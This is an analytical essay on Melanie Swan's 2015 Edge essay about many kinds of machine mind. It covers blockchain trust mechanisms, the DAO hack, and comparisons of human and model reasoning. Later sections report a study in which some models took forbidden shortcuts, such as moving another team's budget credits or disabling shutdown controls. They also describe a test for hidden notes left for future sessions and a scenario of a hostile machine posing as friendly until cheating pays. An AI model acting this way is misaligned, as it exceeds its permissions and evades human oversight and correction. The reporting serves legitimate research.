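# Melanie Swan's 2015 Edge essay on the many possible forms of intelligence

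## The essay and the question it answered

Melanie Swan's *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence* (2015) is an essay of fewer than 1,100 words about the forms that intelligence may take in the future. Swan, a philosopher and futurist, wrote it for Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes essays and conversations by scientists and other thinkers. She argues that humans may share the world with many kinds of machine mind, that these minds may think quite differently from people, and that humans and machines will need ways to trust each other. She writes mostly about what "could" happen.

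### The Edge question

Brockman put one question a year to Edge's contributors from 1998 to 2018, according to *Edge*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore's page of her own answers. He did it partly in homage to a late friend, the conceptual artist James Lee Byars, who had started a "World Question Center" in 1968, according to Nautilus' *What Question Will You Be Remembered For?* (2018). One year Brockman asked for the most important invention of the past 2,000 years. He ended the series in 2018 by asking what the last question was.

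Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) gathers 186 responses to that year's question, which is also its title. Several responses were written by two or three people, which is probably why Popova (2015) refers to 192 thinkers in *What to Think About Machines That Think*, a review of the later book. By the middle of January, newspapers in Germany and Spain were printing selections. The responses total 131,500 words, or about 700 each. Sheizaf Rafaeli, a contributor, told newspaper readers in Israel that Brockman had wanted his response to be shorter than a newspaper column. Swan's essay is longer than average but still compressed, with no references and little room to defend any one step.

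Brockman introduced the question with a two-part prompt, the first part of which was about danger. Philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether computers can "really" think, and Brockman wrote that the conversation had since moved on to how people should deal with the AI that many believe already exists. He borrowed language from three well-known warnings. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied "superintelligence", meaning a machine intellect far beyond the human one. "Our Final Hour" is the title of a book by the astronomer Martin Rees. The physicist Stephen Hawking had recently said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

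Brockman then wrote "But wait!" and turned to the AIs' point of view. He asked what AIs might be thinking about, whether they want or expect civil rights, and whether they have feelings. He also asked what government an AI would choose for us, and what society AIs would build for themselves, or whether their society is also ours. Last, he asked whether humans and AIs would "include each other within our respective circles of empathy". He told contributors to leave out science fiction and Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, who he said deserved a rest.

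Swan's essay mainly answers this second half. Her opening sentence praises the question because it "accords machines otherness in a productive way", and she then recommends considering "the other entity's frame of reference". Brockman wondered whether "their" society is "our" society, and Swan describes a machine culture and economy growing up alongside the human ones. Sheturns his mention of circles of empathy into a call for treating all entities equally. She does not discuss civil rights or the government an AI would choose for us, which were also on his list, and she mentions feelings chiefly as something that has shaped human thinking.

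She touches on the first half only in a few lines about enforcing friendly AI and about "situations of future uncertainty". She does not mention Bostrom, Rees or Hawking, use the word "risk", or estimate how dangerous advanced AI will be. This omission reflects her choice of subject and is not a finding that the danger is small.

Swan also wrote her essay without seeing the other contributors' answers, so it should not be read as a reply to them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, a note on his own answer, wrote that "we did not see the other responses before submitting". Swan hopes for humans and machines "in symbiosis", and the software artist Scott Draves writes in his answer that he sees a symbiosis developing, but they arrived at the word independently. Likewise, the contributors who disagree with Swan, some of them sharply, were not rebutting her essay,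 because they had not seen it.

The answers appeared in print on 6 October 2015 as Brockman's *What to Think About Machines That Think*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, notes in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* that many essays have a different title in the book. Swan's is listed in the contents as "The Future Possibility-Space of Intelligence", between Stuart Kauffman's "Machines That Think? Nuts!" and Tor Nørretranders's "Love". Both of her titles come almost word for word from the essay. The online title is the last sentence of her first paragraph, where she recommends a way of looking at the future, and the book title echoes the closing words of her last paragraph.

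### Swan in January 2015

Edge lists Swan under "Philosophy and Economic Theory, the New School for Social Research", a graduate school in New York. The label may have been added after the essay was published. Edge has updated its contributors' descriptions over the years (economist Richard Thaler's mentions his 2017 Nobel prize), and sources from the time place Swan elsewhere. The author's note in her book *Blockchain* (2015), published in the same month as the essay, describes her as the founder of the Institute for Blockchain Studies and a master's candidate in contemporary philosophy at Kingston University London and the University of Paris VIII. A later biography from IIC, a forum for debate on communications policy, lists a master's degree in philosophy from the New School, so the Edge label isn't evidence that she taught there.

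She had come to philosophy from business. Edge's biography lists an MBA in finance from the Wharton School, management and finance positions at J.P. Morgan and Fidelity, and several start-ups, including DIYgenomics. In June 2014, Arizona State University's College of Law listed her research interests as cognitive enhancement, nanotechnology, synthetic biology, anti-ageing technologies and big data (ASU College of Law, 2014). That background shows in the essay, which lists humans with brain-computer interfaces and humans on nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking) alongside neural networks.

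By January 2015, though, blockchains had become her main subject, and she was advocating for them. They are the only technical means of building trust that she discusses in the essay. The closing chapter of *Blockchain* has a section headed "Large Possibility Space for Intelligence" and another on consensus as a way to foster friendly AI. Later that month, in *Blockchain Consensus Models Increase the Information Resolution of the Universe* (2015), Swan wrote that blockchains "might help" to bring about both friendly AI and a world of multi-species intelligence. Her advocacy explains why an essay about thinking machines turns to blockchains halfway through, but it doesn't count against the argument.

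### The argument in outline

Swan starts from a list. The possibility space of intelligence, meaning the whole range of forms that intelligent entities could take, could include ordinary humans, enhanced humans, uploaded minds, corporations and many sorts of AI. She proposes that we think of the future as a world of "multi-species intelligence", in which several of these kinds live together. ("Species" has no biological sense here.)

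Swan writes that machines will have a different origin from humans. They will not have our evolutionary legacy of striving for resources, status, mates and acceptance, "at least in the same way", so their thinking could be quite different. She prefers to speak of "digital intelligences", with their own ways of thinking, values and cultures, rather than ask whether machines can think.

The essay then gives two present-day examples. People have some discretion over whether to keep a legal contract, but a contract written in code will execute regardless. Human memory fades, which allows forgiveness, whereas machine memory keeps everything.

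Because the two sides differ, they need ways to interact that serve both. Swan calls blockchain technology "one example of a trust-building system" because it works between parties who neither know nor understand each other. It could help enforce friendly AI, though it is "perhaps not a full answer".

Swan puts shared objectives above enforcement. She argues that people should treat all entities equally and put them on common ground for what matters most, such as growth. All entities could fit on one spectrum of capacity for individuation, the ability to grow and realise an expanding potential. She concludes that we should think about thinking machines as entities we want more interaction with.

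The first steps of the argument are conjectures about minds that do not yet exist, and the last are recommendations. Only the two examples in the middle concern the world as it was in 2015. There Swan stops writing "could" and says the examples show that machine culture and values "are already different". Contracts and stored data are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, because people designed both and neither needs a machine that thinks. The examples do show that a rule works differently once a computer applies it, and the proposal about blockchains depends on little more than that.

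### Blockchain, consensus, smart contract, friendly AI

Swan uses these four terms with little or no explanation. One small payment is enough to show how the first three work.

Suppose Ana owes five coins to a program that has translated a letter for her. If both had accounts at a bank, the bank would lower one balance and raise the other, and both would rely on the bank's records. A blockchain does the same job without the bank. It is a shared record of transactions, with a copy on each of many computers. In *Rethinking Authority With The Blockchain Crypto Enlightenment*, her answer to the following year's Edge question, Swan defines it as "the secure distributed ledger software that underlies cryptocurrencies like Bitcoin".

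Ana's computer sends the network a request to move five coins from her account to the translator's, signed with a key that only she holds. The other computers, or nodes, check that the signature matches the account and that the account contains five coins. The payment then goes into a block, a batch of recent transactions, and the block joins the end of the chain.

Without a bank, the nodes themselves must agree on which payments count. Ana might try to cheat by sending the same five coins to two recipients at once, so that half the nodes receive one payment first and half receive the other. The nodes settle on a single version through a consensus mechanism. Bitcoin uses one design, proof of work, in which nodes race to solve a computational puzzle and the winner adds the next block. In another, proof of stake, the network picks a node by a lottery weighted by the coins each has deposited,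 and a node that cheats can lose its deposit.

Old entries are hard to alter because each block contains a reference computed from the contents of the block before it. *Technical intro to Ethereum*, a guide to one of the largest blockchains, explains that changing one block would require changing all the later ones and getting the whole network to agree. Swan calls the ledger "permanent", but *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the United States' standards institute, NIST, says only that nobody can change a published transaction "under normal operation of the blockchain network".

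Suppose that Ana does not want to pay until she has the translation, and the translator does not want to start work until it is sure of the money. They can use a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically. Ana sends her five coins to the program. If the file arrives by Friday, the program passes the coins to the translator; otherwise, it returns them to her. *Introduction to smart contracts* makes the usual comparison with a vending machine, which releases a snack when it receives the right coin, without a shopkeeper having to approve the sale. On Ethereum, such transactions are irreversible. Swan writes that nobody can breach a contract in code, but that it will execute "even if later conditions have changed". If Ana finds out on Wednesday that she no longer needs the letter, the program will still pay the translator when the file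 arrives on Thursday.

The procedure works the same way whether the translator is a person, a company or a piece of software, because the signature and balance that the nodes check look the same in each case. Swan is referring to this when she writes that the system suits "inter-species parties" because each party needs to understand only the code.

Friendly AI generally means AI that reliably acts to the benefit of humans. Swan does not define the term in the essay, but in a November 2014 blog post, which already contains the phrase "large possibility space", she used it for cooperative and moral participants in a society. She connects friendly AI to blockchains through reputational standing, a record of an entity's past conduct that others use to decide whether to deal with it. She thinks important transactions may one day run on networks that execute them only for entities "in good reputational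 standing". On such a network, a translator that had repeatedly taken coins and delivered nothing could no longer get its transactions confirmed, so it could not collect a fee or pay for the computing time it runs on. Swan adds this reputation check to the procedure used for Ana's payment, where the nodes checked a key and a balance, both of which a dishonest translator can have.

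## Why machine minds might not resemble human ones

### The list of intelligences

Swan lists ten possible intelligences. Two are people, either "classic" unenhanced humans or humans enhanced with drugs, wearable devices or brain-computer interfaces. Two more are copies of human brains or minds, in the form of simulations of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) and uploaded mind files. The rest are corporations, listed as "digital abstractions", and five forms of AI: deep learning meshes, neural networks, machine learning clusters, blockchain-based distributed autonomous organisations, and "empathic compassionate machines".

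The AI entries overlap and mix different kinds of things. Deep learning uses neural networks and is a branch of machine learning. A distributed autonomous organisation is a body whose rules run as smart contracts, so it resembles a corporation more than a neural network, and it need not contain anything that thinks. "Empathic compassionate machines" describes a disposition that a neural network or an enhanced human might have or lack.

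The list is broad, but it gives no dimensions along which minds vary. It doesn't show, for example, whether a corporation is further from an ordinary human than an uploaded mind is, or in what respect. Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* writer who also answered the Edge question, partly supplied such dimensions in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a later essay on his blog, The Technium. He argues that intelligence is made up of many abilities, each with its own scale, and that nobody has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus in a single order. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly's list of 26 possible minds is almost as disorganized as Swan's, but most of its entries vary an identifiable trait, such as speed, memory, self-awareness or the ability to make copies.

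The idea predates both lists, since the philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that Sloman's phrase covers the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, published a few months before Swan's essay, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treated all minds as software, argued that there are infinitely many, and surveyed earlier attempts to classify them.

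### The argument from origin

Swan's reason for expecting machines to think differently takes up one paragraph. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Having a body and having emotions shaped human thinking. Emotion, for example, works as a short cut in the fight-or-flight response.
2. Evolution left humans with drives to acquire resources, gain status, find mates and win acceptance from a group.
3. Machines will have a different origin and will not have this legacy, "at least in the same way".
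4. Therefore, machine thinking could be quite different from human thinking.

Swan is less confident about the last step than the one before it. She writes that the origin of machine intelligence will "necessarily" differ from ours, but only that its thinking "could" differ. The third step is also hedged, which allows for machines that acquire drives like ours by another route.

The argument applies to only half of Swan's list. An uploaded mind would keep its evolutionary legacy, and a corporation consists largely of people who have that legacy. Swan seems to recognise this, since her conclusion is about "native machine 'thinking'", which excludes uploaded minds.

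The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third, because something can lack the usual cause of a trait and still have it. Birds and bats both fly, although their wings evolved separately. To reach a firmer conclusion than "could", Swan would have to show that nothing else is likely to give machines human ways of thinking or human motives. Other contributors proposed possible sources of both.

Two of them, however, reached conclusions close to hers. Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, used almost the same phrase as Swan, writing of a "possibility space of viable minds" in which human intelligence fills one small corner. He thought that some human traits would be common in other minds, much as bilateral symmetry is common among animals, but that many minds would also have traits far outside anything that evolved here. He was much more confident than Swan, putting the chance that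 people will manufacture an alien intelligence within 200 years at almost 100%. He thought this desirable because solving problems such as quantum gravity would probably require minds unlike ours.

In *Evolving AI*, Donald Hoffman (2015), a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues from animal behavior. He describes a female mantis that releases a pheromone to attract males and then eats them, and an older booby chick that kills its younger sibling while the mother looks on. A greylag goose will abandon her eggs to tend a volleyball, and a male jewel beetle will try to mate with certain beer bottles until he dies. Natural selection produced all of these behaviors, so possible minds are at least as varied as animal minds.

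Hoffman's cases are better evidence for a wide range of minds than anything in Swan's essay, because the animals exist. But they also complicate her argument, since the mantis and the goose have an evolutionary history, as we do, and it didn't make them think like us. Hoffman also expected AIs to reproduce, compete and evolve as computing resources grow. That would give machines an evolutionary history of their own, and possibly some of the drives Swan thought they would lack. He advised prudence without alarm, as when people avoid rattlesnakes and get flu shots. He would "bet long odds" against AI causing human extinction, but his only argument for those odds was our record of coping with dangerous species.

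### Memory that never fades

Swan uses personal identity as an example to support her claim that machine culture is already different from human culture. People can start again because humans forget, but "perfect" machine memory can act as a "continuous witnessing agent". She thinks this becomes oppressive only when people bring it into human institutions that have not adapted to it, and that it might even help people monitor and improve themselves.

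The social point is a good one, but a database of old arrest records also prevents a fresh start, and a court's paper archive did much the same before computers. People decide how long to keep such records and can set them to expire. Swan is describing a property of storage and a choice about how to use it.

A language model of 2025 or 2026 does not remember in this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights are not a file of the original documents, though a model can repeat some much-copied passages word for word. It retains only the gist of most others and sometimes fills the gaps with invented details. During a conversation, it works from the text so far, up to a fixed limit. Afterwards it keeps nothing unless other software saves notes and feeds them into a later session.

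*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a test built around this memory limitation. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) were given a customer-support job with an approved queue for passing information to the next shift. The test checked whether they would also leave hidden notes for future sessions, which an agent with perfect memory would not need. A company's servers, however, can keep the transcript of a session for years. The server is therefore the permanent witness in Swan's example, while the part of the system that comes closest to thinking forgets a good deal.

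### Machines that learn from people

The philosopher Andy Clark offered the best reason to doubt that machine thinking will be alien. In *You Are What You Eat*, Clark (2015) argued that a machine with general intelligence would have to learn general facts about the world, and that the largest store of these is the words and images people leave online. A machine that learned from this material "may have little choice" but to form concepts like ours, and might even apply emotional and ethical labels roughly as we do. More data of this kind would make machines less alien. Clark called his diagnosis tentative and "at least a little playful".

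If Clark is right, machines can inherit the results of human evolution without going through it. They would not need bodies either, because the data includes descriptions of gut feelings and fear. Clark compared such a machine to a differently abled person who could still come to appreciate baseball.

Companies have since built language models much as Clark described, by training them on huge amounts of human writing, so researchers can now test his prediction. One test compares the models' concepts with people's. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million judgments about which of several objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. The judgments came from people and from two models that are now old, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. From each set of judgments, the researchers worked out 66 dimensions that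 explained the choices, such as whether a thing is related to animals or has a fine-grained pattern. The models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones.

Another test compares mistakes, which are more revealing than right answers because there are many ways to be wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models do well on this version but badly when the soup is on the table instead, although it will obviously get colder. People answered 71% of the problems correctly, and their mistakes weren't just guesses, since a second group tended to repeat its mistakes when given the same problems again. The model that matched people best, gemma-4-12b, was right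 61% of the time, and its results across types of problem correlated with theirs at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, but they matched the pattern of human answers less well.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, using the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The human errors came from a collection covering more than 1,700 people, and the machine errors came from two models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. For each error, they searched for a small change to a correct program that would produce exactly that wrong answer. They found one for 49% of the human errors and for 52% to 63% of the machine errors, depending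 on the setup.

People and machines made similar errors, settling on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red. People's most common wrong answer fitted a rule that picks the rightmost shape, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. LeGris and colleagues then used the edited programs to train classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle. Given one of each, the classifiers would pick out the machine's error 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers did not reliably beat chance for the machine setups that were more accurate than people.

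But people and machines found different puzzles hard. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each machine setup, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between machine setups. A difference in what was measured may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about stronger models. The strongest models looked less human when Studdiford and Lupyan measured which problems people and models got wrong, while stronger models looked more human when the classifiers compared the kind of mistake.

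I don't read these results as confirming Clark's explanation, even where they fit his prediction. When LeGris and colleagues turned one model's reasoning effort down from high to low, its mistaken rules became simpler, going from 19% to 29% shorter than a baseline. That suggests any solver short of time or computing power will settle for simpler rules, whatever it learned from. The sample also leaves out the most capable models, which now solve nearly all of these puzzles and so make few errors to study. And similar behaviour need not come from similar thinking. In their answer to the Edge question, which MIRI excerpts, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan warned that we imagine machines think like us because they act like us, but "they don't think like us at all".

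Still, models running on silicon, without bodies, now reproduce a fair amount of human error, including some that nobody would have designed on purpose. This is some evidence against the view that a different origin must produce a very different mind, and against the Technium essay's claim that only human-like wet tissue can produce very human-like thought. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) calls these models "highly proficient language users", while placing them in an "under-explored portion of the space of possible minds". The paper is about consciousness, and a machine could resemble us in its mistakes without resembling us in consciousness.

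### Whether people can build an alien mind

Rolf Dobelli, a Swiss writer, thought that alien minds were possible but that people could not make them. In *Self-Aware AI*, Dobelli (2015) distinguished "Humanoid Thinking", which extends our own, from "Alien Thinking", which we could not remotely understand. He argued that whatever people build will reflect their goals and values, so it will not stray far from human thinking. Truly alien thinking would require real evolution, with replicators, variation and selection. He estimated that this would take about two billion years with 10<sup>30</sup> microscopic processors spread over the globe, and still roughly a million years if silicon evolved a thousand times faster than cells.

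Kelly gave it 200 years at most, but much of his disagreement with Dobelli is about the word "alien". Both cite face recognition and self-driving cars, Kelly as machines that already do not think like us, and Dobelli as Humanoid Thinking, because they serve human purposes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out more generally that "alienness" in AI can refer to several different properties. Swan's claim that thinking "could be quite different" requires much less than Dobelli's definition.

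Dobelli's main argument also fails to distinguish goals from methods. A company can choose a system's goal without choosing how the system reaches it, and training often finds methods that no engineer wrote down. Dobelli acknowledges that some programs may grow too large for any one person to understand, though he adds that we could turn them off and write better ones. The ARC results show that systems built by people can differ modestly from humans in how they think, and this didn't take two billion years. The results don't show a mind beyond our understanding, and he may be right on that narrower claim.

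### Motives without evolution

The objections so far concern how machines think. An objection to Swan's argument about their goals came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Omohundro (2015) wrote that most systems will meet their goals better if they prevent people from turning them off, gain computing power and money, and make copies of themselves. He called these "rational drives", but they are more commonly called instrumental subgoals, meaning subgoals that are useful for almost any final goal.

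A machine whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play if someone switches it off, and a reason to acquire more processors, because they let it look further ahead. Neither reason depends on emotion or ancestry. In Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro applied the same logic to companies, committees and bacteria, and wrote that these drives are "not restricted to systems that have evolved". He allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

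If this is correct, resource acquisition, the first drive on Swan's list, does not need an evolutionary origin, and status and group acceptance might not either. On the reputation-checking networks she imagines, a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to protect its standing. Of her four human drives, only mate selection has no obvious counterpart. Her hedge, "at least in the same way", still holds, because a machine that wants money in order to play chess has a different motive from a person who inherited the desire from their ancestors. But her claim then depends mostly on that hedge, and the machine's behaviour might look familiar.

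Two other contributors, both excerpted by MIRI, were closer to Swan. The AI researcher Joscha Bach wrote that human desires for power and self-preservation come from primate evolution rather than from intelligence. He expected artificial minds to start with the motives of whoever uses them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought that threatening a machine with execution would have no effect unless someone had deliberately given it a self-preservation function. Omohundro would agree that intelligence supplies no final goals, since he holds that a system's goals are "completely separable" from its reasoning. But he disputes that self-preservation has to be added separately, because a machine that has some other goal and can plan well enough has a reason to keep running.

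The computer scientist Danny Hillis expected much the same behaviour as Omohundro but argued from history. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) predicted that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power—both physical and computational". His precedents are governments and corporations, which people designed to serve the common good but which developed goals of their own. However, corporations are full of people who want money and status for ordinary evolutionary reasons, so corporate ambition is weak evidence that a machine with no people inside it would be ambitious.

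Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues looked for these subgoals in ten recent models. They wrote seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. They tested each model on every task under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

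The models took the shortcut more often when the official procedure could not succeed, in 37 of 210 runs compared with 4 of 210 in the standard version. In one such budget task, a model called GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task.

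That last comparison is the best evidence here for Omohundro, because it changes only whether the shortcut is useful. The other evidence is less favourable to him. Two of the ten models scored zero, which should not happen if having a goal were enough to produce these drives, so training or design must make a large difference. Omohundro did write that careful design could prevent harmful versions of the drives. The tasks were also short, and some of the shortcuts have little to do with self-preservation or resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users, and they caution that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the theory.

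The experiment also cannot separate Omohundro's explanation from Clark's. All ten models learned from human writing, which is full of people who bend the rules when the official route fails. A model that takes credits from another team's budget may do so because the credits are useful, or because people in its position tend to do the same. To tell the two apart, someone would have to run the same tasks on a capable agent that had learned nothing from people.

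## Blockchains as a basis for trust between humans and machines

### Contracts in law and in code

People who sign a legal contract can still break it, which Swan calls "discretionary compliance". If an order becomes ruinous, a supplier can pay damages instead of delivering. The two sides can also renegotiate, and a judge can decide what a vague clause meant. A contract in code "cannot be breached", but it also keeps running after conditions have changed.

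Seventeen months later, events on Ethereum tested both claims. The DAO was a set of smart contracts that worked as an investment fund without managers. People bought tokens and voted on which projects to finance. According to Werbach's *The Siren Song* (2020), it raised about $150 million, or nearly 15% of all the ether (Ethereum's currency) then in circulation.

In June 2016, an attacker began draining the fund before it had financed anything. The attacker called the "split" function, which moved an investor's money into a new fund, and then called it again from inside the first call. Ethereum's creator explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), a notice posted during the attack, that this collected the same ether many times. Fortune (2026) compares the contract to a cash machine that keeps paying out before it updates the customer's balance. It puts the loss at roughly $60 million,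 while Werbach puts it at $50 million.

Strictly speaking, nobody breached the contract. The investors lost their money because the code ran as its programmers had written it. "Cannot be breached" is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, since it means only that the program will run as written, whether or not the parties would have agreed to the result.

However, a built-in delay stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about a month, and Ethereum's developers used the time to prepare a hard fork, a change of rules that can split a blockchain into two incompatible versions. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision, and turned to the community. On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Buterin (2016), in *Hard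 Fork Completed*, called this an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85% of miners, who run the computers that add blocks, were working on the new version. A minority refused to switch and kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still held the ether.

So the people running the computers can stop code from executing if enough of them agree, but they don't always agree. In November 2017 a user deleted a smart contract that many digital wallets made by the company Parity depended on, freezing more than $280 million of ether. Nobody gained from this, but a fork to release the money would have looked like a bailout for insiders, and the ether was still frozen in the summer of 2018. Swan's warning about code that keeps running after conditions have changed fits Parity better than it fits the DAO.

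Both cases weaken her claim that the parties need to understand only the code. Parity's chief executive was the main creator of Ethereum's contract language, so even experts found the code hard to understand. The DAO's investors also depended on people who could change the record. A machine relying on Ethereum in 2016 would have had to predict a human political decision. Werbach cites the sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta, who asked why anyone needs a blockchain if trusted people will make the rules anyway.

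Swan had suggested that a decentralised program, once running, would be difficult to regulate or sue. In July 2017, however, the US securities regulator warned that federal securities law applies to digital assets sold by "virtual" organisations (SEC, 2017).

### How good standing would restrain a hostile machine

Swan's Edge essay covers the mechanism for enforcing friendly AI in only a few lines. She had described it more fully in November 2014 and repeated that description almost word for word in *Blockchain Thinking* (2017), Technology and Society's web copy of a December 2015 magazine article.

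Suppose Ana's translator is secretly hostile to people. Whatever its goals, it will need computing time, a way to prove its identity, and a way to pay and receive money. On the networks Swan imagines, it can't get any of these without a good record, so it has to translate faithfully for as long as it needs them.

This idea is attractive because nobody has to find out what the machine really wants. Swan accepts that malicious machines may "masquerade" as good ones, but says this does not matter because the incentives lead everyone to behave well. She compares such machines to sociopaths, who often lead productive lives in human society.

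She makes this case with varying confidence. Her wording is easiest to defend in the Edge essay, where she calls blockchains "perhaps not a full answer" and, a paragraph later, rejects the division into friendly and unfriendly AI as the wrong frame. An article she wrote with Nam Huynh the same month for the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph contains the phrase "solves the Friendly AI problem". In the Technology and Society article, which falls between the two, she calls blockchains "a credible model of checks-and-balances", perhaps the first, but describes the whole article as highly speculative.

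She gives four reasons in that article:

1. Blockchains are code, which machines readily understand.
2. The record is permanent and public, so anyone can see what an AI is doing.
3. Nobody can modify a smart contract once it is running, so the AI will not change its behaviour afterwards.
4. Consensus can shut out entities with bad reputations. Swan considers this the most important reason.

The claims about visibility and fixed behaviour hold, at best, for a program that runs entirely on a blockchain. A large neural network runs on ordinary servers and sends transactions to the chain, because running it on the chain would require every node to repeat its calculations. The public record would show that the translator had bought computing time, but not how it used that time. Its owner could also replace the underlying model without changing any smart contract.

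### What the network can check

Trust therefore depends mostly on reputation. Each node can check the signature and balance behind Ana's payment from data already on the chain, and will get the same answer as the others. Consensus establishes that a transaction obeys the protocol, but the data doesn't show whether the translation was any good, let alone whether either party means well.

*When Thinking Machines Break The Law* (Schneier, 2015), another answer to the same Edge question, describes a good example. Two Swiss artists gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on random items from an anonymous online market. It bought jeans, trainers and a baseball cap with a hidden camera, but also ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. A payment for a fake passport is as valid to Bitcoin's nodes as a payment for jeans.

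Somebody therefore has to judge conduct and record the judgment on the chain. Swan's article mentions "oracles", services that supply smart contracts with outside information, but everyone who relies on an oracle has to trust it. She was also uneasy about leaving the judgment to the whole network. In an undated abstract, *Blockchains, Smart Contracts, Consensus Trust, and Pluralistic Morality*, she called it "terrifying", or at least a possible limit on liberty, that an entity might depend on "the monolithic crowd" for even the simplest operation.

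Her remedy was to have members of an entity's own community vouch for it and to reward those who vouched correctly. This would protect minorities with unusual values, but it would also protect a community of dishonest machines that vouched for each other. Someone would still have to decide which vouching was correct.

The scheme also covers only actions that need the network. A machine could persuade a person to act for it, break into a badly secured server, or copy itself onto hardware outside the system.

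Exclusion from the network threatens only a machine that wants what the network controls. The proposal therefore depends on machines seeking resources as a means to their other goals, though Swan doubts whether they will share the human drive to acquire them.

### When cheating pays

An example with invented numbers shows when the threat of exclusion works. Suppose the translator earns 10 coins in each round of honest dealing, and each round counts 0.9 times as much to it as the round before. Honest dealing is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 coins. If the translator instead cheats a client out of 50 coins and the network permanently excludes it, it ends up with 50 coins instead of 100, so cheating does not pay.

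This assumes that the network can recognise the translator afterwards. If a new identity is free, the translator can take the 50 and deal honestly under another name from the next round. Cheating is then worth 50 + 0.9 × 100 = 140, more than the 100 from dealing honestly throughout. To deter it, a new identity must cost at least (50 − 10) / 0.9, or about 44. Honest newcomers would pay that fee too, and would need more than four rounds of earnings to recover it.

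No fee deters cheating if the gain is large enough. A translator that can take 500 at once does better by cheating and leaving for ever, even if cheaters can never return. This is the most serious case for friendly AI, because a capable machine might behave well until it can gain more by cheating once than by dealing honestly from then on.

The result also depends on how much the machine values future rounds and how often the network detects cheating. If each round counted less than 0.8 times as much as the one before, honest dealing would be worth less than the 50 gained by cheating. A machine that expected its owner to replace it soon might discount the future that heavily. If the network caught only four cheats in ten, a single cheat followed by honest dealing would be worth 50 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 104, slightly more than the 100 from staying honest.

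Schneier doubted that punishment would deter machines. He wrote that they probably won't feel shame or care what other machines think, and that it is unclear what fining or imprisoning one would mean. The legal system works mainly by punishing offenders after the fact, which deters others, and this fails if no punishment makes sense. He compared the problem to suicide terrorism, where the threat of later punishment is irrelevant. In the illustration, the prospect of losing the 100 coins of honest income deters a machine only if it wants them.

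He did think reputation works on people. In a later essay, excerpted in Schneier's *Essays Tagged "Edge"*, he called it a security mechanism older than our species and wrote that people are "finely tuned" to perceive and remember it. Machines may not be tuned to do this.

Exclusion does have one advantage over a fine, though, in that it can protect others even if the offender doesn't care. Schneier mentions an obnoxious party guest who isn't invited again, which protects the next party. Shutting out a dishonest translator would likewise protect later clients, provided that it couldn't come back under another name.

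### Registries for AI agents

Part of the machine economy that Swan described now exists. AI agents choose and pay for services without a person reviewing each deal. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that x402, a protocol for such payments, processed more than 160 million of them in the year before June 2026. By October, operators had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets.

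*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) proposes a standard for giving these agents a public record. It sets out three registries, for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of the agents' work. The identity and feedback registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026 and were on more than 20 networks by September, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. The standard was still a draft, and its developers had withdrawn the registry for independent checks to rework it.

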